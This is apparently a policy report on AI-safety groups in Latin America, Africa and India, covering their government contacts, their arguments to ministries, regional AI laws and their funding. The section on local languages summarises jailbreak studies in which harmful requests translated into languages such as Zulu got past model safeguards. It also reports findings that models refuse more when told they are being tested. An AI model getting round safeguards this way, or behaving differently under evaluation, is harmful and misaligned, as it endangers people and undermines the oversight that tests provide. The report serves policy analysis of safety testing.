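ORCG works on three risks: AI, biological disasters and a sudden loss of sunlight. Biological disasters include natural pandemics, laboratory accidents and bioterrorism. A sudden loss of sunlight would occur if a nuclear war, a supervolcano or an asteroid threw up enough particles to darken the sky, and it would ruin harvests around the world.

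ORCG's *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks*, first published in January 2024, explains that these three risks were chosen because scientists and politicians neglect them. The risks can also combine, since AI could help somebody design a pathogen, and different disasters can have the same consequences, such as broken supply chains. The same reasoning could justify covering other dangers, such as extreme global warming, so the choice partly depends on what a small team can handle.

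Because ORCG covers several risks, it can offer each country something different. Argentina and Uruguay might still be able to feed themselves and export food to their neighbours after a loss of sunlight. Central America is one of the places where new animal-borne diseases are most likely to emerge. ORCG's reasons for Latin America to work on AI are less specific, and include Uruguay's success in attracting Microsoft and Google and the chance that AI will worsen inequality and political instability. Argentina's agriculture officials can already start planning for a nuclear winter, but it is harder to say what its digital office should do about a misaligned model.

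Because of its wider range, ORCG can also approach disaster agencies, whose job already includes preparing for rare events, whereas ILINA and the Cape Town groups mostly need the attention of ministries that promote technology. But ORCG found that, even after COVID-19, only three countries in the region (Ecuador, Panama and Uruguay) included epidemics and pandemics in their risk-management plans, each with a brief mention. Agencies that give pandemics so little space are unlikely to start work soon on loss of control over AI.

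### What ORCG recommends

ORCG wants every country in the region to have a national AI plan and an AI law, and wants both to require attention to the technology's risks. Each country would name a body responsible mainly for AI. That body's risk assessments would feed into the national process for identifying and managing disasters.

Governments would also monitor AI in public services. For example, if a hospital used AI to shorten its waiting lists, officials would keep checking the system for discrimination. They would also make sure that any AI a power company added to the grid could withstand a cyberattack. Market inspectors could require a supplier to fix or withdraw a dangerous product. ORCG also urges governments to take part in international negotiations on AI.

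Most of this would be acceptable to a development-focused ministry, but little of it is specific to frontier AI. ORCG asks for strict safety standards for training models in the region, but developers train almost no frontier models there. Its AI proposals do not include a safety institute or tests for dangerous capabilities.

The general part of the report contains the most useful idea for frontier risk. ORCG recommends that each ministry take responsibility for catastrophic risks in its own field, that the national disaster body supervise the ministries, and that an independent commission audit the results. For example, if a digital ministry wanted every clinic to use the same foreign chatbot, it would have to manage the risk, and people with no stake in the project would check whether it had done so.

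### Contacts with governments

The table lists the main official contacts that ORCG has described in its yearly reviews and funding appeals.

| Government | Date | Contact | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 2023 | Joined a public register of risk-management associations and contributed to preparations for the 2024–2030 disaster plan | Food |
| European Union | 2023–2024 | Sent comments on the AI Act and joined working groups on the code of practice for general-purpose AI | AI |
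| Mexico | 2024 | Discussed work with IMSS, the social security institute, on how its hospitals responded to COVID-19 | Pandemics |
| Spain | 2024 | Had contact with AESIA, the agency that supervises AI | AI |
| Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Spain | 2025 | Worked with their delegations to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, on managing new critical risks | Several, including advanced AI |

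In Latin America, ORCG's work covers AI only in the OECD work, as one risk among several. ORCG also dealt with regional offices of the United Nations and wrote a report on emerging diseases in Guatemala.

Argentina is the strongest case. In mid-2023, *Riesgos Catastróficos Globales needs funding* (2023), an appeal under the group's earlier name, announced that Argentina had invited the group to contribute to its national plan. The appeal predicted that this would be the first such plan in the world with a section on a sudden loss of sunlight. JorgeTorresC, Ulloa and colleagues (2023) reported a slightly smaller success at the end of the year in *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023*. A technical commission had put ORCG's chapter on extreme food catastrophes into its working manual.

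The invitation to contribute counts as step three on the scale of access, invited work. The chapter would be a good candidate for step five if the final plan kept it, because few other organisations were asking Argentina to prepare for a nuclear winter. But a working manual is not the plan itself, and ORCG does not mention in its review of 2024 what happened to the chapter. Either way, the success concerned food. It shows that a small group can interest an Argentine office in a very unlikely disaster when the office already does that kind of planning and the group brings a finished text.

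### Spain and the EU AI Act

ORCG is reportedly based in Spain, and much of its AI work has been about the European Union's AI Act. The timing was good because Spain held the presidency of the EU's Council in the second half of 2023, when negotiators settled the final text. The rules for general-purpose models were among the hardest points to agree on. ORCG published a position paper for the last round of talks and another on how to define highly capable AI.

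ORCG's theory of change says that legislators adopted several of its proposals. Its *Retrospective of our contribution to the EU AI Act* makes the more modest claim that ORCG contributed information towards a formula that sets duties according to criteria such as the amount of computation used to train a model.

The modest version is easier to believe. The papers and the final text both contain the idea, so ORCG has some support on the first two questions of the test for influence. It has none on the third, because many people were proposing compute thresholds at the time and an American executive order of October 2023 had already used one. ORCG may well have helped negotiators understand the idea, but nobody can show that the Act would have been different without ORCG.

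Working on European law was a reasonable choice for a group worried about frontier risk, because an American developer will take an EU rule far more seriously than a Guatemalan one. But a European rule protects a Peruvian hospital only if the developer applies the same safeguards everywhere or Peru adopts something similar. ORCG is not known to have submitted comments on a Latin American AI bill. The three papers it lists from its EU campaign are also in English, so a legislative adviser in Bogotá would need a translation.

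### Whether ORCG is still active

ORCG is probably still working on AI, but there is little public evidence of its activity after April 2025. It has had trouble raising money from the beginning. In 2023 it warned that it would have to pause at the end of September, then raised $95,000 for another six months. In November 2024, *Don't Let Other Global Catastrophic Risks Fall Behind* (JorgeTorresC, JuanGarcia and Bas, 2024) reported that ORCG had money for AI but not for pandemics, food or general risk management. In April 2025, *Emergency call for ORCG support* (JorgeTorresC, JuanGarcia and colleagues, 2025) asked for at least $55,000 within a month, which would determine whether those other projects could continue.

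The AI work had more secure support. Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Risk Explorer* describes a two-year grant for a website that gives policymakers information about AI risk scenarios. ORCG had secured the grant by December 2024, so the money could last until about the end of 2026. In May 2026, Guillem Bas's EA Forum profile still listed Bas as ORCG's AI policy lead, but this is weak evidence that ORCG was still active, because people often forget to update their profiles. There is no known announcement that ORCG has closed.

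This funding pattern creates a problem for ORCG's original plan. Its closest work with a Latin American government was on food, and its Mexican contact came through work on pandemics. If ORCG can pay only for AI work, it may lose the subjects that gave officials in the region a reason to talk to it. Argentine planners who had worked with ORCG on food might have been willing to hear about AI later. Planned work on Brazil's food supply and an emergency exercise with Argentine officials both depended on money ORCG was struggling to raise.

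### BAISH: from an introductory course to a paper

BAISH, founded by Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo, is probably the largest AI safety community in Latin America, with a couple of hundred members. Most of its activity takes place around the University of Buenos Aires.

A student can begin with an in-person course that BAISH runs with BlueDot Impact, a provider of AI safety courses. Members then write code to reproduce experiments from recent safety papers at weekly workshops, which teaches them how the methods work and where they fail. They can also present papers to one another in a club. The next stage is a research sprint, often through a hackathon run by Apart Research, where a small team tries to get a first result in a few days. The longest stage is AISAR (AI Safety Argentina), a six-month scholarship with a mentor and a stipend. It gives a student time to turn an idea into a paper,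 perhaps for an academic conference workshop.

The results are closer to mainstream AI safety research than most work in the other cases. Members have studied whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. They have also worked on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a less capable judge can decide which is right. Two projects have more obvious uses for a government. In one, members built tools to make tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers more reliable, and in the other they looked for weaknesses in a proposed moratorium on superintelligence.

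BAISH cannot yet be placed on the scale of access because it has no documented meeting with an Argentine official or legislator and no known submission. This is hardly a failure for a group that set out to train researchers, but BAISH has missed some promising audiences. ORCG notes that Argentina has held workshops on preventing bioterrorism at a maximum-security laboratory run by Senasa, the food and animal health agency. The people at those workshops would readily understand why it matters whether an AI model can help a novice handle a dangerous pathogen. Joining the public register, as ORCG did, could also give BAISH access to policymakers.

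A more serious weakness is that graduates have few places in the region to continue this work. No Latin American university has a permanent laboratory for technical AI safety, with its own professors and computing budget. A weekend project can show that a student has talent, but developing the idea takes another two years. In practice, the training mostly prepares people for jobs abroad.

That may be the right result for some of them, since an Argentine researcher could probably do more about loss of control in London than in Buenos Aires. But Argentina loses out, because if its Congress asked for a technical witness on frontier AI, most of the people with enough experience might be living abroad. A few permanent research posts would help with both problems, because a senior researcher could supervise AISAR scholars and answer questions from officials.

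### Two programmes that closed

Two other well-known training programmes, Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship, have shut down. Condor Camp was founded by Brazilians. The AI Futures Fellowship ran at ITAM, a private university in Mexico City, and some ILINA alumni attended it.

Neither programme is known to have published an explanation for its closure. Lack of money is one possible reason, since their field had few donors and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had already ended some outreach in Latin America. Another is that young programmes depend heavily on a few organisers, who may leave for research jobs. A university can also host a fellowship for years without funding it permanently.

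Their closure matters for policy as well as training. A group needs several years to learn how a ministry works and become known to its staff, and most of those contacts are lost when a fellowship closes. In Mexico, the closure also ended a frontier-risk programme at a university in the capital while politicians there were drafting AI rules.

### What the region's AI laws leave out

Peru has gone furthest in regulating AI of the four Spanish-speaking countries. Its Law 31814 and the regulation issued under it in 2025 were the first binding general AI rules in Latin America to take effect. Chile and Colombia each have a bill (Boletín 16821-19 and PL 043/2025, respectively). In Mexico, the governing party, Morena, has led work on a bill that uses a traffic-light system to classify risks.

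All four countries drew on the EU's AI Act, and their texts focus on how people use AI systems. In its 2024 review, ORCG also identified risk categories and foreign influence as the main trends in the region's AI rules. Like the Kenyan and South African drafts, rules that focus on use could fail to cover a dangerous general-purpose model.

As of June 2026, neither the four countries' texts nor Brazil's PL 2338 appeared to contain a compute threshold, a provision on loss of control or a special category for models with dangerous general capabilities. This finding is most reliable for Peru, whose rules are already in force. Legislators in Chile, Colombia and Mexico can still amend their bills, and may have done so since.

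Latin American drafters borrowed the European framework's categories for everyday uses of AI but left out its provisions on the most capable models, including the compute criterion that ORCG had supported in Brussels.

Their choice is defensible. A compute threshold would apply to no company in Lima or Santiago, and a foreign developer could ignore a small regulator's demands. Even the EU, with its much larger market, has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate as developers learn to build stronger models with less computation.

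But a country could get some of the benefit without measuring anything. Its law could require a developer whose model counts as a systemic risk in the EU to give the local regulator a summary of the safety tests it has already done for Europe. This would add little work for the developer, and the regulator would at least know the results before a ministry bought the model. The rule would still need a penalty, such as exclusion from public contracts.

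These governments have come closest to regulating a severe AI risk in their work on weapons. Peru's rules ban autonomous weapons. In February 2023, every country in Latin America and the Caribbean except Nicaragua, Grenada and Dominica signed a statement calling for a binding treaty on them, according to ORCG. Costa Rica, Ecuador and Mexico then helped sponsor the first UN General Assembly resolution on the subject. The region also created the first nuclear-weapon-free zone in a heavily populated area, under a 1967 treaty. Its diplomats therefore have experience that most digital ministries lack in dealing with dangerous technologies their own countries do not build. However, a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover an AI agent that escaped its developer's control, so someone would still have to persuade those diplomats to take up that problem.

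## How the groups recast frontier risk for development ministries

Ministries responsible for jobs and clinics rarely have their own reason to worry about frontier models, so the groups appeal to what the ministries already want. They use four main arguments: safety helps people adopt AI, safeguards fail in local languages, dependence on foreign AI undermines a country's sovereignty, and AI-assisted attacks threaten national security. An official could accept any of these arguments without accepting much of the groups' original concern about frontier risk.

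### Safety as a condition for adoption

Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan argue in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (2025) that government spending on safety should increase both AI use and investment, contrary to the warning officials often hear that safety rules will slow AI down. They reason that people use a technology when they expect it to work without hurting them, and that investors prefer countries with clear rules. Sumaya Nur Adan had earlier co-written ILINA's 2023 paper on Global South countries. In a scholarly version, *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries (Extended Abstract)*, Wiaterek and Perlo also argue that safety matters for countries that do not build frontier models.

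Their best evidence is a 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica, which hit more than 20 government agencies, led to a national emergency and cost about 2.4% of annual GDP. A finance minister can easily understand such a loss, although it is less than half of ILINA's threshold of 5% of GDP for severe damage. The article also puts the cost of cybercrime in Africa in 2021 at "10% of their gross domestic product (GDP), or $4.12 billion", but $4.12 billion is about 3% of Kenya's GDP alone, so the groups should leave this figure out of their briefings.

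The historical examples are weaker. Wiaterek and colleagues credit the success of M-PESA, Kenya's mobile-money service, to its security and institutional backing. But Kenya's central bank let M-PESA start in 2007, years before the country had a law on mobile payments, so a minister could cite it as a success for light regulation. Wiaterek and colleagues also cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated, as a project that ignored local risks, and this example does support checking safety before spending the money.

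The main difficulty is that public trust depends on failures people can see. A clinic chatbot that recommends the wrong dose will soon lose its users. A model that could help somebody make a pathogen might work perfectly in every clinic until somebody misused it. A minister who accepts the adoption argument will therefore pay mostly for reliability. Wiaterek and colleagues also write that public trust in AI is already high in these countries, which gives the minister less reason to spend money on building it. (ILINA's 2024 paper treated the same trust as a weakness, because it makes people easier to manipulate.)

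They could reply that a country with high trust has more to lose from one large failure. This is reasonable and keeps some frontier risk in the argument, mainly attacks on infrastructure. The argument still mostly leaves out loss of control, because an official can achieve all the promised benefits of adoption without considering it.

### Safeguards in local languages

The claim that safeguards fail first in African and Asian languages became popular because of one experiment. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on translations of harmful English requests from a standard benchmark. Fewer than 1% of the requests got a harmful answer in English, compared with 53% in Zulu. GPT-4 refused 17% of the Zulu requests and gave unclear answers to the other 30%. Combining several low-resource languages, meaning languages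 with little text available for training, raised the rate of harmful answers to about 79%.

This suited the groups well because it concerned a ministry's own citizens and gave local speakers an obvious role in the testing. The 2025 brief for the Africa AI Council still cited GPT-4's failure in Zulu, but that result is now out of date. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) found that translation alone into African languages had become mostly ineffective against commercial models.

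*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 986 prompts in each of seven African languages. It sorts the models' answers into harmful ones, refusals, and off-target ones, where the model apparently had not understood the prompt. The table shows four of the 16 models and the average for all 16. The figures for African languages are averages for six of the seven, excluding isiXhosa.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Off-target, English | Off-target, African languages |
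|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Grok-4 | 23.1% | 9.0% | 4.8% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
| Average of 16 models | 15.8% | 17.2% | 6.1% | 20.1% |

Refusals fell from 78% in English to 63% in the African languages, but nearly all of the difference came from models failing to understand. A ministry buying a chatbot would still want to know if it doesn't understand Yoruba, but that is not a frontier risk. The lower refusal rate could become one as models learn the languages better. Between two versions of Grok, nonsense answers to one set of Amharic prompts fell sharply and harmful answers rose.

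Local content made a clearer difference than language. When Akinode and colleagues adapted Western requests to African settings, GPT-5.2's rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 7% in English and from 0% to 11% in Swahili. This is a better argument for local testers than the old Zulu result, because even an English-language test needs someone who knows the country. People also need to read the answers, since the AI model that graded them agreed with native speakers 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic.

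Other recent tests found safety gaps of different sizes between English and other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) tested a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. No native speaker checked the labels, but the test took only about two hours on a laptop. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested two older open models in ten languages, in a joint exercise by members of the international network of institutes, including Kenya. Safeguard results in the other languages were within about 10–15% of the English results, and English did worse than some of them on privacy.

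For India, *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) reports that a model's answers to the same prompt got the same safety label in all 12 Indic languages only 12.8% of the time. This is a very strict measure, because a single different label counts as disagreement. Even if each language independently had an 84% chance of getting the usual label, all 12 would match only about one time in eight.

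The direction of the gap also depends on the model. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 refused harmful requests more often in five Indian languages than in English, while Alibaba's Qwen3 refused them less often. In every language, all the models refused more when the prompt stated that they were being tested. A ministry's own test could therefore make a model look safer than it would be in use.

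The Brazilian benchmark MiJaBench doesn't support the language argument, although AI safety groups might be tempted to cite it. Brito, Rios and colleagues ran nearly 44,000 prompts on 14 models and found in *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) that the gaps in protection between minority groups, as large as 42% within one model, were smaller in Portuguese than in English. Portuguese is also not a low-resource language.

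The groups can still say that safeguards vary between languages in ways nobody can predict without testing, and that the cheap models a poor ministry might buy can be much worse. But somebody in Lagos who wants help with a serious attack can write in English, so fixing the Yoruba safeguards does little to reduce the danger. The groups' best reply is that the people and tools that test a public-service chatbot can also test for dangerous misuse.

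*Inspect India Evals* (2026) is a good basis for recasting frontier risk for development ministries. It tests whether models help with fraud involving Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, or UPI, its payment system. It also includes 50 harmful requests in English and four Indian languages, on subjects such as cybercrime and drug synthesis. A frontier-risk group could add harder tests for biological and cyber misuse.

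Someone still has to write those tests. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) warns that Kenya's Kiswahili tests of AI agents, however careful, do not cover harmful chatbot answers in Kiswahili. An official could see that a national institute had tested Kiswahili and assume that the work was finished. The concern about misuse still holds under this argument if the right tests exist, but loss of control has little to do with which language people use.

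### Sovereignty and gradual disempowerment

Most officials already dislike depending on foreign technology. Kenya's technology envoy called AI built without African culture an existential threat. Timcke (2024) writes in *Towards Tech Self-Determination* that the technical standards built into imported systems act as "a kind of shadow regulation", and argues for an African safety institute partly for this reason.

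This worry resembles a theory of loss of control called gradual disempowerment. "Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humanity could lose its influence without any AI rebelling. Economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI does more of the work at lower cost, organisations that keep using people risk falling behind. Eventually companies and states depend much less on people and have less reason to serve them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might ignore its citizens, as some oil-rich governments do.

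The effects can also reinforce one another. Highly automated companies become richer and lobby for laws that favour automation, which makes them richer still. Each step may look like an ordinary improvement in efficiency, so people may never decide to stop.

Latin American officials may recognise part of this argument. Around 1950, the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch argued that countries exporting raw materials and importing manufactured goods would fall further behind, because the price of their exports tended to drop relative to that of their imports. Later dependency theorists added that local elites profited from the arrangement and had little reason to end it. As in gradual disempowerment, nobody needs to intend the harm, and whoever loses bargaining power struggles to regain it. ILINA's point about countries that compete on cheap labour fits both theories, because Kenya would lose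 one of its few sources of bargaining power if foreign companies stopped needing its workers.

Dependency theorists worried that poor countries would lose power to rich ones, while Kulveit and colleagues worry that people everywhere will lose it to systems that nobody steers. A government that builds its own AI can reduce the first problem but worsen the second, because a Kenyan-owned system can replace a Kenyan tax officer as thoroughly as an American-owned one. A minister who accepts the sovereignty argument may simply subsidise more data centres, as India does and Kenya's draft policy proposes.

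The groups can answer by defining sovereignty as the ability to check a system and refuse it, whoever owns it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) shows how far African evaluators are from this. It covers 12 African projects and the network's three published joint tests, and identifies who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computers, funding and model access it needed. African teams that designed a test but didn't control those resources had at most partial independence.

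In the 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated material into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model itself. Adan and colleagues call the Kenyan team the country's AI safety institute, although Kenya has not yet set one up. Their co-author Benjamin Rosman chairs South Africa's policy panel, so at least one ministry's adviser already knows this argument.

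A ministry could use the sovereignty argument to demand direct access to models and the right to publish its results. Addressing gradual disempowerment would take more, such as a rule requiring a tax office to keep enough trained staff to work for a month without its AI system. There is no public record of a group asking a ministry for anything like this. The sovereignty argument preserves more of the concern about loss of control than the adoption or language arguments do, but only if the group insists that people, as well as nations, must stay in charge.

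### Security after the cyber results of 2026

Security officials already prepare for attackers, and frontier models make attackers more capable. In September 2025, Research ICT Africa linked AI harms in Africa to weak cybersecurity infrastructure, and Wiaterek and colleagues cited early signs that Google's Gemini models could help with cyberattacks. The evidence became much stronger in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its "Critical" cyber rating.

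The groups have made surprisingly little use of this. ILINA's two main papers came out before the Hugging Face incident. SAFL has come closest with its competition to secure AI agents in India's public systems, which began in August, but there is no public record of a submission to a ministry that cites the 2026 results.

People closer to government have spoken publicly about such threats, including Ravindran in June and Emmanuel Kata of Kenya's ICT Security Directorate in September. The ministries have been slower to address them in policy texts. Published accounts of Kenya's July draft mention cybersecurity incident reporting, but none describes a passage on the new abilities.

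This argument risks moving AI policy from a civilian ministry to a security service. A government could cite the threat of AI-assisted hackers to justify reading its critics' messages, and foreign companies might give African researchers less access to models once models became a security matter.

A group can reduce this danger by asking for measures that would help any hospital or bank, such as tested backups, faster software updates and a duty to report attacks. It can also ask the government to give the work to a civilian cyber agency. With these limits, the security argument keeps more of the original concern than the others do. The argument is about AI-assisted attacks, so an official cannot accept it and ignore them. It extends fairly naturally to loss of control, because a network administrator has to take many of the same steps against a criminal using a model as against an AI agent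 acting on its own. The group would still have to talk to the health ministry about biological misuse.

### Orembo and the harms of deployment

Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa makes a more basic objection, about what counts as a safety problem. She sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, which puts her organisation, like KICTANet, at step four on the scale of access. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive people or assist a biological attack. Deployment risks come from how the system, the institutions using it and the society around it affect one another.

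Her examples include a credit-scoring system that excludes informal workers, a digital identity programme that people cannot meaningfully refuse, an automated welfare system with no way to appeal, and translation systems that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". A model could pass every frontier safety test and still cause all of these harms. Remedies such as transparency reports also depend on courts, regulators and journalists being able to act on what a company discloses, so where they are weak, disclosing a problem may change nothing.

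Participants in a session at the New Delhi summit also argued that AI systems fail because of the institutions around them as well as their technical flaws (Digital Watch, *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact*, 2026).

Orembo calls the frontier-risk concerns about deception, weapons and loss of control legitimate. ILINA can fairly reply that its own work on the portability gap makes much the same point as her criticism. The network has also started to test for ordinary harms such as fraud and privacy violations, although Kiswahili was the only African language in the ten-language test.

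The disagreement is about speed and scale. ILINA counts a harm as severe only if it comes suddenly, while Orembo writes of "slow violence". If a lender's AI unfairly refused loans to a million market traders over ten years, she would call it a safety failure, while ILINA's definition would exclude it however much it harmed the traders. The groups can't settle this by changing their wording, but they can say openly that they work on sudden disasters and that other organisations are better placed to work on slow ones.

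The groups could still cooperate with Orembo on institutions. She wants a regional safety institute under the African Union that could test imported systems, including frontier models, and share scarce experts between countries. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes something similar. They would then argue over which tests the institute should run first, and a group that had supported it from the beginning would have a better chance of influencing that choice.

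### Whether severe risk takes attention from present harms

Other critics think the focus on frontier risk takes attention and money from people AI is already hurting. The University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) raises the questions of whose water cools a data centre and whose job disappears when a call centre adopts chatbots. Chinasa Okolo, opening a Brookings panel in February 2025, said accounts of AI safety often put Western perspectives and technical risk ahead of wider harm to society. Ravindran's objection, that existential risk is the wrong place to start, is more about persuasion.

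The groups usually reply, as Grace Chege of ILINA did, that present and future harms are connected. This argument works for cyberattacks and surveillance, but not for data centres' water use. It also doesn't address the objection about scarce staff. If a ministry has three AI specialists and one of them spends a year on loss of control, the other two have to do all the other AI work.

There is little sign so far that frontier risk has displaced present harms in these countries' policies, since it takes up little space in official texts. The critics have a stronger case about international conferences and donors, which have given frontier risk much more attention. The groups can avoid most of the conflict at a ministry by asking for small additions to work it already plans instead of a separate programme. For example, a contract to buy a chatbot could require a few tests for dangerous capabilities.

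### A small forum for frontier safety and a wider one for benefits

A different proposal would largely keep development ministries out of the debate over frontier risk. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) proposed splitting the summits into two tracks. Track 1 would bring together leading AI countries and companies to discuss how to govern the most capable AI. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would cover how AI can serve the public. Track 1 members would choose the hosts and set their own agenda, and most work on political declarations would take place in their track.

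The reasoning behind the plan is that a small group can reach agreements that a large one would dilute. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* also describes Bletchley's narrow focus as useful because the United Nations and others were already discussing AI's wider social effects and how to share its benefits. The New Delhi declaration supports the case for a small group, since it has many signatories and does not address frontier risk. By mid-2026, governments had begun to meet in roughly this pattern without formally adopting the plan. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a G7 meeting where frontier AI executives joined the leaders, followed within weeks by a UN dialogue for all 193 member states.

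The problem is the membership that Velasco and colleagues suggest for Track 1. Their 16 possible members include India, China and the United Arab Emirates, but no African or Latin American country, not even Kenya, which already belonged to the network of safety institutes. They do want the summits to include Global South perspectives, and they list geographical diversity among the factors to consider. But a minister in Nairobi who saw the list could reasonably conclude that frontier safety was other countries' business, which is the belief the groups are trying to change.

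Adan also co-wrote this proposal, although according to the memo, its authors don't necessarily agree with every recommendation. Eight months later, she and her co-authors wrote in the Brookings article that Global Majority countries must take part in international AI governance because existing forums often sideline their interests. Timcke similarly argues that Africa cannot just receive technologies developed elsewhere.

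The two positions are compatible if Track 1 admits some countries that mainly use frontier AI. The memo's criteria allow this because they include "established or developing regulatory frameworks" as well as technical strength. Brazil could apply on the basis of its AI bill, and Kenya on the basis of its draft policy and its work in the joint tests. Their governments would first have to want to join. A group in Nairobi or São Paulo could give them a reason by pointing out that Track 1 members could ask developers to share dangerous-capability results with the countries that buy their models.

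## Who pays the groups, and what national law allows

Most of the documented funding for the frontier-risk groups comes from one American grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It has mainly funded training, which helps explain why the groups have many alumni and little contact with ministries. Kenyan law allows groups to accept foreign money and spend it on influencing policy, while India's rules make policy work with foreign money risky.

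### The documented grants

Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, usually supplies the money. Both publish short notices with an amount and a purpose, such as Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* and *Condor Camp* (2024). Two of the dates below come from Good Ventures' *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* (2024) and *AI Safety Argentina* (2025).

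AI Safety South Africa listed its income on Manifund in 2025 while raising money for its research fellowship. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) names the Cape Town hub's two funders but gives no amounts.

| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cecil Abungu (ILINA) | Open Philanthropy | $294,000 | Not published | Fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism |
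| AI Safety South Africa | Open Philanthropy | $117,000 | By autumn 2025 | General support |
| AI Safety South Africa | UK AI Security Institute | $134,000 | 2025 | Research on the science of evaluations |
| Cape Town research fellowship | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $30,000 | 2025 | Fellowship costs |
| Cape Town research fellowship | Cooperative AI Foundation | $100,000 (pledge) | 2025 | Fellowship costs |
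| African Hub, Cape Town | Canada's IDRC and Britain's foreign ministry | Not published | 2025 | Research centre |
| ORCG | Open Philanthropy | $110,000 | Not published | AI policy research and science diplomacy in the EU and Latin America |
| ORCG | Good Ventures | $212,510 | October 2024 | AI Risk Explorer website |
| AI Safety Argentina | Good Ventures | $77,000 | March 2025 | Six-month student scholarships |
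| Angela Aristizábal | Open Philanthropy | $390,155 | Not published | Research programme at ITAM, Mexico City |
| Condor Camp, Brazil | Open Philanthropy | $301,197 | June 2023 | Summer programme on existential risk |
| Condor Camp, Brazil | Open Philanthropy | $652,465 | 2024 | The same programme |
| CeRAI, Chennai | Google | $1 million | December 2022 | Setting up the centre |
| Digital Futures Lab and Karya | IndiaAI Mission | Not published | October 2025 | Gender bias in farming models |

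BAISH has no documented grant of its own. The Argentine money went to the AISAR scholarships, which BAISH counts as part of its programme. According to Good Ventures, two other people, Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martínez Suñé, organised the scholarships at the University of Buenos Aires' computer science institute.

No public record shows who pays for the Secure AI Futures Lab (SAFL) in Delhi. OpenForge's *Impact Academy*, an Indian government record of SAFL's workshop at the New Delhi summit, files the event under Impact Academy and lists Varun Agrawal as both co-head of Impact Academy and co-founder of SAFL. Impact Academy may therefore support the lab, but no published grant confirms it. The other two listed speakers came from the company Lucid Computing, but that doesn't show that the company paid for anything.

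### Where the money comes from

Philanthropy linked to effective altruism accounts for about $2.28 million in the table, including the Cooperative AI Foundation's pledge. Open Philanthropy recommended about $2.15 million of that. The total covers several years and includes two programmes that have closed, so the groups never had that much to spend at once.

Foreign governments account for $134,000 of the groups' funding, all from Britain's institute. That figure excludes what Britain and Canada give the Cape Town hub, whose budget could easily be larger than all of AI Safety South Africa's grants combined. British money also helps pay for drafting Kenya's AI policy.

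The only documented grant from an AI company to any of these groups is Google's to CeRAI, which is not one of the frontier-risk groups. In Latin America, Amazon's cloud business and the regional development bank CAF have supported LatamGPT, an open language model built in the region to give it one of its own. Safety testing seems to have had little part in the project.

Domestic funding is the hardest to find, and the table lists no amount for it. The IndiaAI Mission selected Digital Futures Lab and Karya for a project to build public benchmarks but did not announce how much funding they would get. Universities in Cape Town and Buenos Aires provide rooms, staff and a reputable address, which a small group would otherwise have to pay for. Latin American science councils fund a lot of AI research but have no known programme for AI safety. Some organisers use their own money.

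Only ORCG's two grants, worth $322,510 or about 14% of the EA-linked money, are explicitly for policy work or information for policymakers, and part of that sum was for work in Europe. Most of the rest paid for fellowships, scholarships and camps. A group can use general support to prepare a submission to a ministry, but it has to spend most of a fellowship grant on fellows. If donors want more influence on national policy, they could pay one person to follow a single ministry for three years, which would cost less than most of the grants in the table.

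### Checking the $800,000 estimate

One rough estimate puts Open Philanthropy's support for AI safety in Latin America at about $800,000 across a handful of grants. Four of the published grants, two to ORCG and one each for the Argentine scholarships and the ITAM programme, add up to $789,665.

The estimate therefore seems sound if it covers only grants specifically about AI. It leaves out Condor Camp, which taught students about existential risk in general. Adding Condor Camp's $953,662 more than doubles the total, to about $1.74 million. Open Philanthropy also gave $653,072 to Tlön, a translation group, for material on AI safety and other catastrophic risks, though it is unclear how much of that served Latin American readers.

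The $789,665 total could also overstate spending on AI safety inside the region, because ORCG worked on the EU's AI Act and its website is for policymakers anywhere.

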